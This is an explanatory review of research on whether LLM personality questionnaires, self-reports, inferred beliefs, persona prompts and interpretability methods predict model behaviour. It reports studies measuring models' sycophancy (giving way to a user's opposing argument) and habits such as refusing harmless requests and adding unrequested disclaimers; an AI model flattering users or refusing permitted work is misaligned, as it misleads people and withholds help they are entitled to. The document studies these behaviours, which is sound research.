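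Calling a model agreeable because it agrees with the statement "I am considerate" adds nothing unless the label also predicts something besides that answer. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that a model always gives some answer, so a researcher can always compute a score for a trait such as psychopathy, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. Getting the same score twice doesn't settle the matter, because a test can give consistent results without measuring the trait. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports fairly stable psychological profiles but leaves checking them against behaviour out of scope, so developers can't yet use these profiles to predict what the models will do.

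### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran the missing check on 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models post-trained to follow instructions. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Another covered self-regulation, which is roughly self-control. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different system prompts and levels of randomness. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

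- For risk-taking, a model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, and a bad card lost points and ended the game.
- For stereotyping, it assigned words such as "joy" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated its confidence in the same answer again. This gave one score for overconfidence and another for inconsistency.
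- For sycophancy, it gave a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

The predictions came from studies of people, in which, for example, extraverted people tend to take more risks and agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

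The 24% is more than chance alone would usually produce, so the questionnaire answers seem to carry some information about behaviour. But one can't tell from a trait's name which way the association runs. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models and more among the six large ones. Someone who expected an "agreeable" model to be more sycophantic, as they would expect of an agreeable person, would have been right about the large models but wrong about the small ones.

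The largest models did better overall. The association had the same direction as in humans 82% of the time for Qwen3-235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. All 12 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Han and colleagues left reasoning models for later work. The results therefore come from models several generations old, and the improvement with size was a reason to expect better from newer ones.

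They also intervened by adding a prompt that described an agreeable character. They then used a regression to predict from a model's scores whether the prompt had been present. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt had been present by about 52 (β = 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 1.03 (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). In the earlier example of a trait score T = u + v, where only u affects behaviour, this prompt would be raising only v.

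Han and colleagues worded the persona in three ways, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one significant result, so it would be slightly too strong to say that the persona had no effect on behaviour. The task is also narrow, because an agreeable person might give way over where to have dinner but hold firm on whether to sacrifice a stranger.

### What the scores measure

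One explanation is that the questionnaires measure a habit of answering rather than a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 measures of attitudes to risk. A good questionnaire on neuroticism mixes forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both.

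Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items, R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2
response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale, F and R are both 4, so its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. It would look anxious on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and calm on one with only reverse-keyed items. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item.

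Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among about 21,000 people. Proprietary models, the most capable in the study, showed less bias than open models but more than the average person. The bias also explains why earlier work could find such questionnaires reliable. On measures that were almost entirely forward-keyed, the models' answers were consistent enough that a psychologist would normally infer a coherent trait, but this consistency fell to around zero on balanced measures.

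Replacing the questionnaire with a task doesn't necessarily help. If the risky gamble is always option B, a preference for the letter B can look like a taste for risk. Meyer and colleagues found the same loss of consistency in choice tasks once they balanced the positions of the options. When a study infers a trait from choices, it is worth checking whether it varied those positions.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Personality Without Persons?*. They chose the Big Five questionnaire whose items made most sense for a language model and gave it to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so the questionnaire was measuring closer to two dimensions than five. Comparisons of base models with their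 post-trained versions suggested that post-training moves answers towards socially desirable ones. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), the same team had earlier assessed models' test answers against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that they did not fully meet any of them.

The scores also change with the order of the questions, which shouldn't matter. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues put the same questions to open models in 250 random orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to single questions had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points on a five-point scale. An average over a whole trait should vary less, but where models hardly differ from one another, as Zierahn and colleagues found, even small shifts could change which of two models looks more agreeable. Letting the models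 reason before answering usually increased the variation, and rewriting the questions to suit language models didn't reduce it.

### Better questions

Human traits may be the wrong vocabulary for language models, because some of the behaviour they describe, such as going to parties, doesn't apply to models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about models' own habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers and refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five dimensions, including guardedness and verbosity, and were highly consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

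Human ratings of the models correlated with those of a panel of language models at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. But the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was slightly below average for guardedness by its own answers but nearly two standard deviations above average according to human raters. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models that estimate is still compatible with zero.

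Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges. Self-reported responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *Personality Illusion*, tried another way to improve prediction. They point out that even in people, broad traits predict particular acts weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while stated intentions reach about 0.47. They therefore asked models whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a specific card game, instead of whether they were "someone who is cautious". They tested 11 models, some from the earlier study and some newer,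 such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with the questionnaire and task both in the same conversation and in separate ones.

The correlations below are calculated within each model, across about 54 combinations of prompt wording and sampling settings, and then averaged over models. The last column shows how closely the behaviour itself matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
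|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, answers to specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07.

The sycophancy row shows that a correlation can be misleading when the questionnaire and the task share a conversation. If the questionnaire comes first, its questions and the model's answers become part of the prompt for the task, so a model that has just written that it will resist pressure is continuing a text in which it resists pressure. The correlation vanished when Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, because the questionnaire had been changing the behaviour it was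 supposed to predict.

On stereotyping, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, whichever way the conversations were arranged. A developer could still use these self-reports to predict behaviour, but only by knowing about the reversal. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

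### Traits read from actions

Models may still have stable habits, but these results show that asking them is a poor way to find out. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) therefore turns questionnaire items into scenarios in which a model has to recommend one of two actions. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) identified traits without a questionnaire, starting from published records of models working as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a command line. Their final sample had 27,803 records from 80 models on 12 kinds of task.

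From each record they extracted 318 features, such as how often a model states a plan or uses the word "please". They adjusted these for the task and for the software that ran the agent, then kept the features that behaved like traits. 179 features were stable for the same model on the same kind of task. Of those, 118 also carried over to other kinds of task, and 79 of the 118 distinguished one model from another. A feature counted as carrying over if its average correlation between tasks was at least 0.3. That threshold is fairly low, but it means a model's ranking on one kind of task helps predict its ranking on another.

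The 79 features reduced to six traits, which were almost unrelated to the models' self-reports. The correlation was 0.12 between how often a model stated plans and its self-reported conscientiousness, and 0.07 between an "energetic" style and self-reported extraversion. The comparable correlation in people is about 0.30.

The trait names can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues call a model "responsible" if it writes as though working alongside the reader, with plenty of "we", "you" and "thanks". A manager who read that a model is highly responsible would probably expect it to double-check its work, but nothing in the measurement supports that. Four of the six traits describe writing style. "Planful" is probably the most useful trait in practice, since models that kept stating their plans also completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). However, newer models both plan more and are more capable,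 so the planning may not be the cause.

### Beliefs inferred from decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a much narrower label. They asked whether a model acts as though it had a definite degree of belief about a single fact, which is close to what interpretationists require before they attribute a belief. The facts concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

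Each domain had 500 cases, and a model gave 16 outputs for each case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. In one, the model was only asked what to do, for instance whether to screen the patient. In four it was given a threshold ("screen if the probability is at least 20%"), in four it was offered a bet, and in four it was told how much worse it would be to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. The numbers matched, so that a threshold of 20%, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm should all lead to the same decision.

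Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. For each yes-or-no decision j,

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant αⱼ sets how readily the model says yes to that decision in general, and βⱼ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief. When a model states a probability, the formula for that output makes the statement equal z on average, with some noise. These restrictions are what make the test meaningful. With no limits on how outputs may depend on z, one number could encode any behaviour at all. Here a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely.

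They estimated the constants on one set of cases. Then, for new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores rose broadly with general capability. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

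A harder version of the test asked for predictions about kinds of question, or whole domains, that had played no part in the fitting. For this, one pair of constants had to serve every framing:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. Suppose α is 0, β is 2 and a model's belief that a patient is ill is 0.3. The formula gives a 75% chance that the model recommends screening when the threshold is 20%, and a 42% chance when it is 33.3%. It gives the same probabilities when the prompt expresses the threshold as a bet.

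Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two framings and tested them on the third, did the same with domains, and then did both at once. In all three tests, predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but lost much more accuracy for weaker ones. The weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher degree of belief than they needed to make the equivalent decision, so their answers depended on the wording as well as on z.

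z captures something about the particular run, not just the patient. Any sensible reader finds some profiles more alarming than others, so 16 answers about the same alarming profile would tend to agree even if z described only the patient. In an additional experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, then asked for answers that continued from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from judgements that followed the same reasoning than from judgements that followed different reasoning about the same patient. Part of the belief therefore belongs to one conversation and not to the model in general.

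Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, which favours capable models because they can write down a probability and compare it with the given threshold. This coherence is real and useful for predicting behaviour, but it might be weaker when a model has to act without reasoning first.

### Why broad traits fail where specific beliefs succeed

Han and colleagues test whether a model's general self-description predicts its behaviour in a card game. Smolin and Wilder test a much narrower generalisation, from one question about a patient's kidneys to another about the same patient's kidneys. Even their hardest test keeps the structure of the problem fixed, with one unknown fact and one decision that depends on it. They don't test whether a belief that a patient is ill predicts unrelated behaviour such as flattery.

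Some self-reports predict behaviour well, so the distinction between self-reports and choices doesn't fully explain which measures work. When a model states the probability that a patient is ill, it is in a sense reporting on itself, and for the best models this number alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Whether a self-report predicts behaviour probably depends on what the model has to know. To state a probability, it uses the same information about the patient that it will use to make the decision, but to say whether it tends to be guarded, it would need accurate information about its own habits. Contreras's results suggest that models mostly don't have that information or don't report it.

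The comparisons also differ. A personality score is supposed to distinguish one model from another, so a model that tends to choose high numbers appears to have more of the trait. Smolin and Wilder compare one model's answers across hundreds of cases. If the model leans towards "yes" regardless of the case, αⱼ accounts for that tendency, and answering "yes" every time can't put two patients in the right order. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found is therefore much less of a problem here.

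A capable model's belief about a definite fact is a reasonable basis for predicting its decisions about that fact, even when the question changes form. A trait taken from a questionnaire needs to be tested against the behaviour in question, in a separate conversation, before it is a reasonable basis for prediction. Habits measured from actions are a better basis than untested questionnaire traits but a weaker one than factual beliefs.

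Both Han and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder changed only the text that a model received and the randomness of its answers, not its weights or activations. Han and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained versions, but they used both as released and didn't try to predict the effects of the training.

Smolin and Wilder varied the questions about a belief but did not set the belief itself to a chosen value. One could test this directly by changing "diabetes: No" to "diabetes: Yes" in a patient's profile, estimating the new z from the stated probability alone, and checking whether all 13 decisions shift as the formula implies. The effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict because it could change what a model believes about the patient, how readily it acts on a given belief, or both, and measuring z beforehand wouldn't show which.

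## Whether persona effects carry over to new questions, wordings and models

Han and colleagues' agreeable persona changed how models described themselves but barely changed how readily they gave in to a user. A persona's name is therefore a poor guide to what its prompt will do. Measuring the effect directly is safer, but someone who has measured how "You accept moderate risk" changes one model's answers will also want to know whether the result holds for other questions, after an edit to the prompt, or in the model's replacement.

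Zhou and colleagues tested new questions, wordings and models. They found regularities that predicted answers to new questions in some models, but these mostly didn't carry over to other models. Within one model, the regularities held under some changes to the prompt much better than under others.

### Measuring a persona effect

A persona effect is the shift in a model's log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), when one attribute of the persona changes. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 50% when the prompt describes a cautious person and 73% when it describes a risk-taker. The log odds are 0 and 1.0, so the effect is 1.0. A change from 73% to 88% would also be an effect of 1.0.

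Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies, using 287 short statements such as "You use a wheelchair for mobility." Each prompt contained one statement, a situation and a forced choice, for example between joining a neighbourhood clean-up and visiting an exhibition. The questions covered opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

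### Predicting answers to new questions

The multiplier g that turns an effect x in the base model into gx after post-training is called a gain. Shared scaling, the simple baseline, uses one gain for everything. The alternative gives each attribute its own gain for each of the three kinds of question, which makes 171 gains. Extra gains can only improve the fit to the 181 questions used to estimate them, so Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on the 45 new questions, using the score

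Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared actual effects)

This is 0 for a prediction that personas have no effect and 1 for a perfect prediction. A "point" is a hundredth of Q².

In OLMo-3, using separate multipliers instead of one shared multiplier raised the score by 3.1 points, from 0.624 to 0.655, and reduced the typical error by about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds. The improvement in Qwen2.5 was 1.3 points, and in the other five pairs it was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The shared multiplier alone scored between 0.62 and 0.79 in every pair, so most of what this method could predict came from the base model's own responses and that one multiplier.

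Reporting gains separately still shows exceptions that an average would hide. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, strengthened persona effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, came closer to strengthening all the effects uniformly. Compared with predicting no change, applying one multiplier to every effect reduced the error by only 3% in the first stage but by 73% in the second, although both stages changed the effects by similar amounts. The contrast was milder in OLMo-2 and Tülu. How well a single multiplier predicts the changes seems to depend on the kind of training.

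### Borrowing gains from another model

A developer who has estimated all 171 gains for one model might hope to reuse them for the next. In reuse with one amplitude, the developer multiplies all the source model's gains by a single number, β, chosen to suit the target model. Refitting instead means estimating new gains from the target model's answers.

An invented example shows how the methods differ for one attribute, risk tolerance. Suppose the source model has a gain of 2.2 for risk tolerance and 1.8 for religion. In the target model, two questions show effects of risk tolerance that go from 0.5 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 1.75 after training. Refitting by least squares gives

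g = (0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.75) / (0.5² + 1.0²) = 2.25 / 1.25 = 1.8

Suppose the same calculation gives 2.2 for religion, and that the two attributes' base effects are equally large overall. The shared gain is then 2.0. Reuse has to keep the source's ratio between the two attributes, and the best amplitude is

β = (2.2 × 1.8 + 1.8 × 2.2) / (2.2² + 1.8²) = 7.92 / 8.08 = 0.98

On a new question, risk tolerance has an effect of 1.0 in the target's base model and 1.7 after training.

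| Method | Predicted effect of risk tolerance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Reuse with one amplitude | 0.98 × 2.2 = 2.16 | 0.46 |
| Refitting | 1.80 | 0.10 |

Here, reusing the source's gains is worse than ignoring the differences between attributes. Real models behaved similarly. Seven pairs allow 42 transfers from one pair to another. In 40 of them, reusing the source's gains with one amplitude predicted worse than the target's own shared scaling, and the difference was significant in 29. In OLMo-3, using gains from the other six pairs lowered predictive performance by 1.8 points on average, while refitting them raised it by 3.1.

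Using one amplitude is a strict test because it applies the source's pattern to the target at full strength. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried predictions of the form (u + v·g)x, where g is the source's gain and both u and v come from the target. If v is zero, the prediction doesn't depend on the source. This form removed the significant losses, but its median advantage over shared scaling was only 0.03 points. When an adapted prediction works in a new model, its success may therefore be due entirely to the adaptation.

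Noisy estimates seem to explain little of why borrowed gains fail. When Zhou and colleagues estimated a model's gains from separate halves of the questions, the two sets agreed well, with reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.92. Between different models, the median correlation of these patterns was 0.24 after subtracting each pattern's average. Simulated noise also reproduced only a small part of the losses. Even though Tülu and Llama-3.1 start from the same base model, neither benefited significantly from the other's gains.

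The evidence is strongest for OLMo-3. In most of the other pairs, the differences between attributes were too small to show whether borrowing them could help. All the evidence comes from forced choices in fairly small models. A gain also can't represent an effect that post-training creates from nothing.

Persona effects carry over rather better than gains, which describe how training changes those effects. Zhou and colleagues took one post-trained model's effects, rescaled them once and used them to predict another model's. The median Q² was 0.47, so a persona prompt that moves one model's answers often moves another's in the same direction. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found something similar in seven older models given 162 personas. The atheist persona ranked among the ten most accurate in every model on a test of common misconceptions.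 But the effects varied greatly in size. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst persona was about 21 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and under 5 in GPT-4.

### Changing the prompt around the persona

Zhou and colleagues replaced the standard wording, which addressed the model as "you", with a questionnaire about "the respondent". In all six pairs tested, refitting to the new wording predicted significantly better than reusing the old measurements with one amplitude. The advantage ranged from 0.8 points in Qwen3 to 3.9 in OLMo-3.

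Removing the switch from "you" to "the respondent" between the two prompts didn't improve the predictions in either of the two models checked, although the switch was an obvious possible cause of the errors. Qwen3 was a partial exception to the general result, because its old gains still predicted better than shared scaling after the rewording.

Each prompt included four worked examples before the real question. Changing only these examples did less damage, and the old gains beat shared scaling in four of the six pairs. A separate test of 16 attributes in five models used prompts that placed the persona in the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia or India. Gains from one country achieved 86% to 96% of the improvement that refitting achieved in another. All of these prompts were in English, so the test did not cover changes of language.

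After a change of both wording and examples, the correlations between the old gains and the new ones were between 0.97 and 0.99. However, an uncentred correlation, which compares the numbers as they stand, can be this high even when the old pattern no longer applies. In the invented example above, the source's gains were 2.2 and 1.8, and the target's were 1.8 and 2.2. Their uncentred correlation is 7.92 / 8.08, or 0.98, because both lists consist mostly of a shared 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 leaves 0.2 and −0.2 for the source and −0.2 and 0.2 for the target, a correlation of −1, because training strengthens the first attribute more in the source model and the second more in the target.

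When Zhou and colleagues subtracted the shared average from the real gains, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The earlier correlations were high mostly because training strengthens persona effects in general, which shared scaling already captures. Predicting new answers is a better test because it measures only what a pattern adds to shared scaling.

Most people who use a persona prompt have one finished model and no base version to compare it with, so they need to know whether effects measured under the old wording predict effects under the new one. In five of six models, the old measurements were still useful, scoring between 0.69 and 0.81 without any adjustment. In Qwen3 they scored only 0.28, but rescaling them all by a single multiplier raised the score to 0.81. The rewording had mainly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded, which a few new measurements would have revealed.

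*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) also supports the distinction between direction and size. It compared models' advice under a persona prompt that named a native language with their advice in that language. Across three wordings of the persona, 14 of 17 measures of style differed in the same direction, and the three reversals involved differences that weren't significant. The sizes of the differences depended on the wording.

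Adding more information about the person is a harsher test. Zhou and colleagues placed single traits inside full profiles, some of them thousands of tokens long. In base models, a trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. These effects were so small that numerical precision changed some of the results for Qwen2.5. Trait effects are therefore clearly unstable across profile lengths, and measuring one with a one-line persona is little help in predicting the effect of the same line in a long biography.

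With only eight questions per attribute, refitting from scratch was worse than reuse in every case. It works better to estimate new gains but pull them towards a starting pattern unless the data clearly support different values. With 64 questions per attribute, which required about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models, this method had a better median result than both kinds of reuse in all 12 combinations of model and template tested. Pulling the estimates towards the old gains had no detectable advantage over pulling them towards one shared gain, so the old measurements added little once there was enough new data.

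### What a share of variance shows

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variation in behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the underlying model. Chang and colleagues gave five models five persona prompts each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations answered questions from Reddit and judged one another's answers for kindness, without knowing which model had written them. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

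That is a fair reading of the 21%, at least for these five prompts. The 79% is harder to interpret. With T for the score, the calculation splits the total variance as follows:

Var(T) = average variance within each model + variance of the models' averages

The persona's share is the entire first term, including variation due to the same persona affecting different models differently, as this invented example with two models shows.

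| Model and persona | Score if the effect carries over | Score if it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, empathetic | 3 | 3 |
| Model 1, corporate | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2, empathetic | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2, corporate | 1 | 3 |

In each column, both models average 2, so the persona's share is 100%. But in the second column, the empathetic prompt raises kindness in Model 1 and lowers it in Model 2, so a prediction based on Model 1 would get the direction of the effect wrong for Model 2.

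The format of a prompt can shift a persona's scores considerably even when it accounts for little of the overall variance. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and fill in a 36-point symptom questionnaire. They wrote each persona in three formats with the same meaning. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the format for 0.5% and the model for 0.3%. Yet the moderate persona averaged 15.1 points when the prompt gave its traits as numerical ratings and 21.1 when it described them in words, a difference about a third as large as the gap between the low and moderate personas.

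Format's share of the variance is tiny partly because the gap between the low and high personas, which scored about 1 and 29 points, dominates the total. Numerical ratings also lowered the moderate persona's score but slightly raised the high one's, so the effects of format partly cancelled when averaged across personas. Similarly, the stage of the conversation accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in outside ratings of the models' behaviour, although the high persona's rating fell by 3.5 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns.

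A share of variance also depends on what a study includes. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, objected that dividing the variance in a trait between genes and environment describes one population in one range of environments and doesn't show what a change of environment would do. EigenBench's personas were all respectable. Adding a cruel one would probably have raised the share of variance attributed to persona without changing how any model responds to the original five.

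Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) observed this dependence in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a small social network of language models with personas copied from real AI accounts on the platform Moltbook. They rotated the assignments so that different models played the same persona, and counted the comments each member received per post.

| Models in the network | Share from the underlying model | Share from the persona |
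|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The share of variance in popularity explained by the underlying model tripled as networks included more models. It also depended on which models were included. Excluding every two-model run that contained Magistral-Small raised the share from 10.2% to 25.2%, while excluding those with GLM-4 lowered it to 2.3%. None of these figures can therefore be taken as the model's general influence on popularity. On held-out data from the four-model networks, the underlying model still explained 32% of the variance, but predictions from the persona were worse than guessing the average.

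The persona prompts clearly changed the writing, despite their small share. A simple classifier could identify which of 43 personas had written a text 33% of the time, about 14 times the rate expected by chance. It identified the model 92% of the time. But the changes due to personas had little influence on how many comments a post attracted. EigenBench found a much larger share for personas, which doesn't conflict with this result because it measured kindness, a trait some of its personas addressed directly.

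A direct comparison is more informative than a share for predicting the effect of an intervention. When Roytburg and Ippolito kept the persona and changed the model behind it from gpt-oss-20b to Magistral-Small, comments per post fell from 11.5 to 8.9. This comparison shows the direction and size of the effect of a specific change, and others can test whether it holds in another network.

Researchers can still use shares to decide what to measure first. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared models' survey answers with those of matched people. The variance explained by the persona, divided by the variance of the human answers, was 0.617 for Gemini, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.192 for people. Withholding the three most influential attributes from the prompt removed about half of the variation the persona had explained, so the shares did identify attributes that mattered. But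 the models then relied more on a few of the remaining attributes, which made up for 14% to 19% of the lost contribution, so subtracting the original shares would have overestimated the effect of withholding the three attributes.

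## Predicting the effect of a changed prompt from internal activity

Zhou and colleagues learned how a rewording changed persona effects by asking each model the questions again. Someone who knew how a model works out its answers might not need to do that, because they could check whether the usual computation still runs on the new prompt and trust the answer only if it does. Huang and colleagues tried this, and their results are the strongest evidence so far for relying on mechanistic descriptions when a prompt changes.

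One way to predict the effect of a changed prompt is to identify the procedure a model uses on ordinary prompts and then look for it on altered ones. The reasoning is that a model which answers most questions of some kind correctly probably has a systematic procedure for them. Its answer to an unusual version of the question is probably right if the procedure also runs there, and probably wrong if something disrupts it.

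### Locating a causal variable

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied how a model called Alpaca answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $4.00 and $9.00? Item: $6.50." A model could compute two intermediate variables, whether the price is at or above the lower bound and whether it is at or below the upper bound, and answer yes if both are true. It could also find the midpoint of the range and check whether the price is within half the range's width of it. The paper set out four candidate causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers can't show which one a network uses.

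Interchange interventions can, because the candidates have different intermediate variables to swap. The difficulty is knowing which activations to swap, since a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a direction r, of length 1, in activation space. To copy the variable from a source run with activations s into a base run with activations h, researchers change only the component along r:

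h(new) = h + (r·s − r·h) r

If a layer has just two neurons, with r = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, −1) and s = (1, 3), then r·h = 1 and r·s = 3, so h(new) = (3, −1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 0.6). The component along r is now 3, as in the source run, and the component at right angles to r is unchanged. Replacing either neuron's entire value with its value from the source run would have copied part of the variable mixed with something else.

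To learn r, researchers start from an arbitrary direction and pick two prompts. They use the causal model to work out what the answer to one prompt should become if a variable such as P took its value from the other. They then make the corresponding swap in the network and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjust r to move its answer closer to the predicted one. Some variables need several directions, which are learned together.

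Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price. They also noticed that when P is false, the model seems to answer no without checking Q.

### From a variable to a prediction

Counterfactual simulation uses the located variables to test a new prompt. Suppose the prompt has an unfamiliar currency sign, the range is 4.00 to 9.00, the price is 6.50, and the model answers yes. If it got there by the usual procedure, its activations should represent both P and Q as true. A researcher can check by copying each of them into ordinary dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. These two are invented:

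| Ordinary prompt | Normal answer | Copied from the new prompt | Expected answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 5.00 to 8.00, price 3.00 | No, because P is false | P | Yes |
| Range 2.00 to 6.00, price 7.00 | No, because Q is false | Q | Yes |

The researcher repeats this with many ordinary prompts and scores the new prompt by the share of runs that give the expected answer. If the strange currency sign has disrupted the price comparison, the copied activations won't clearly encode "true", so more runs will still give "no" and the score will fall.

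The expected values can come from the numbers in the new prompt or from the model's own answer, since a yes implies that P and Q are both true. With the model's answer, the method can be used even when nobody knows the right answer, but it would miss a mistake in which the network clearly represents P as true when the price is too low.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no activation swaps and often doesn't require the model to generate its answer. Researchers train a small classifier on ordinary prompts to read the variable's value from the located activations. On a new prompt, they check the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 98% for "P is true" suggests that the computation went normally, while 55% suggests that it didn't.

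### Results on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with confidence scores and with correctness probes, which are trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used five tasks and altered each in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the question asked.

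On the price task, replacing the dollar sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The methods differed greatly in how well they identified the wrong answers.

| Method | AUC-ROC, ordinary prompts | AUC-ROC, changed currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
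| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

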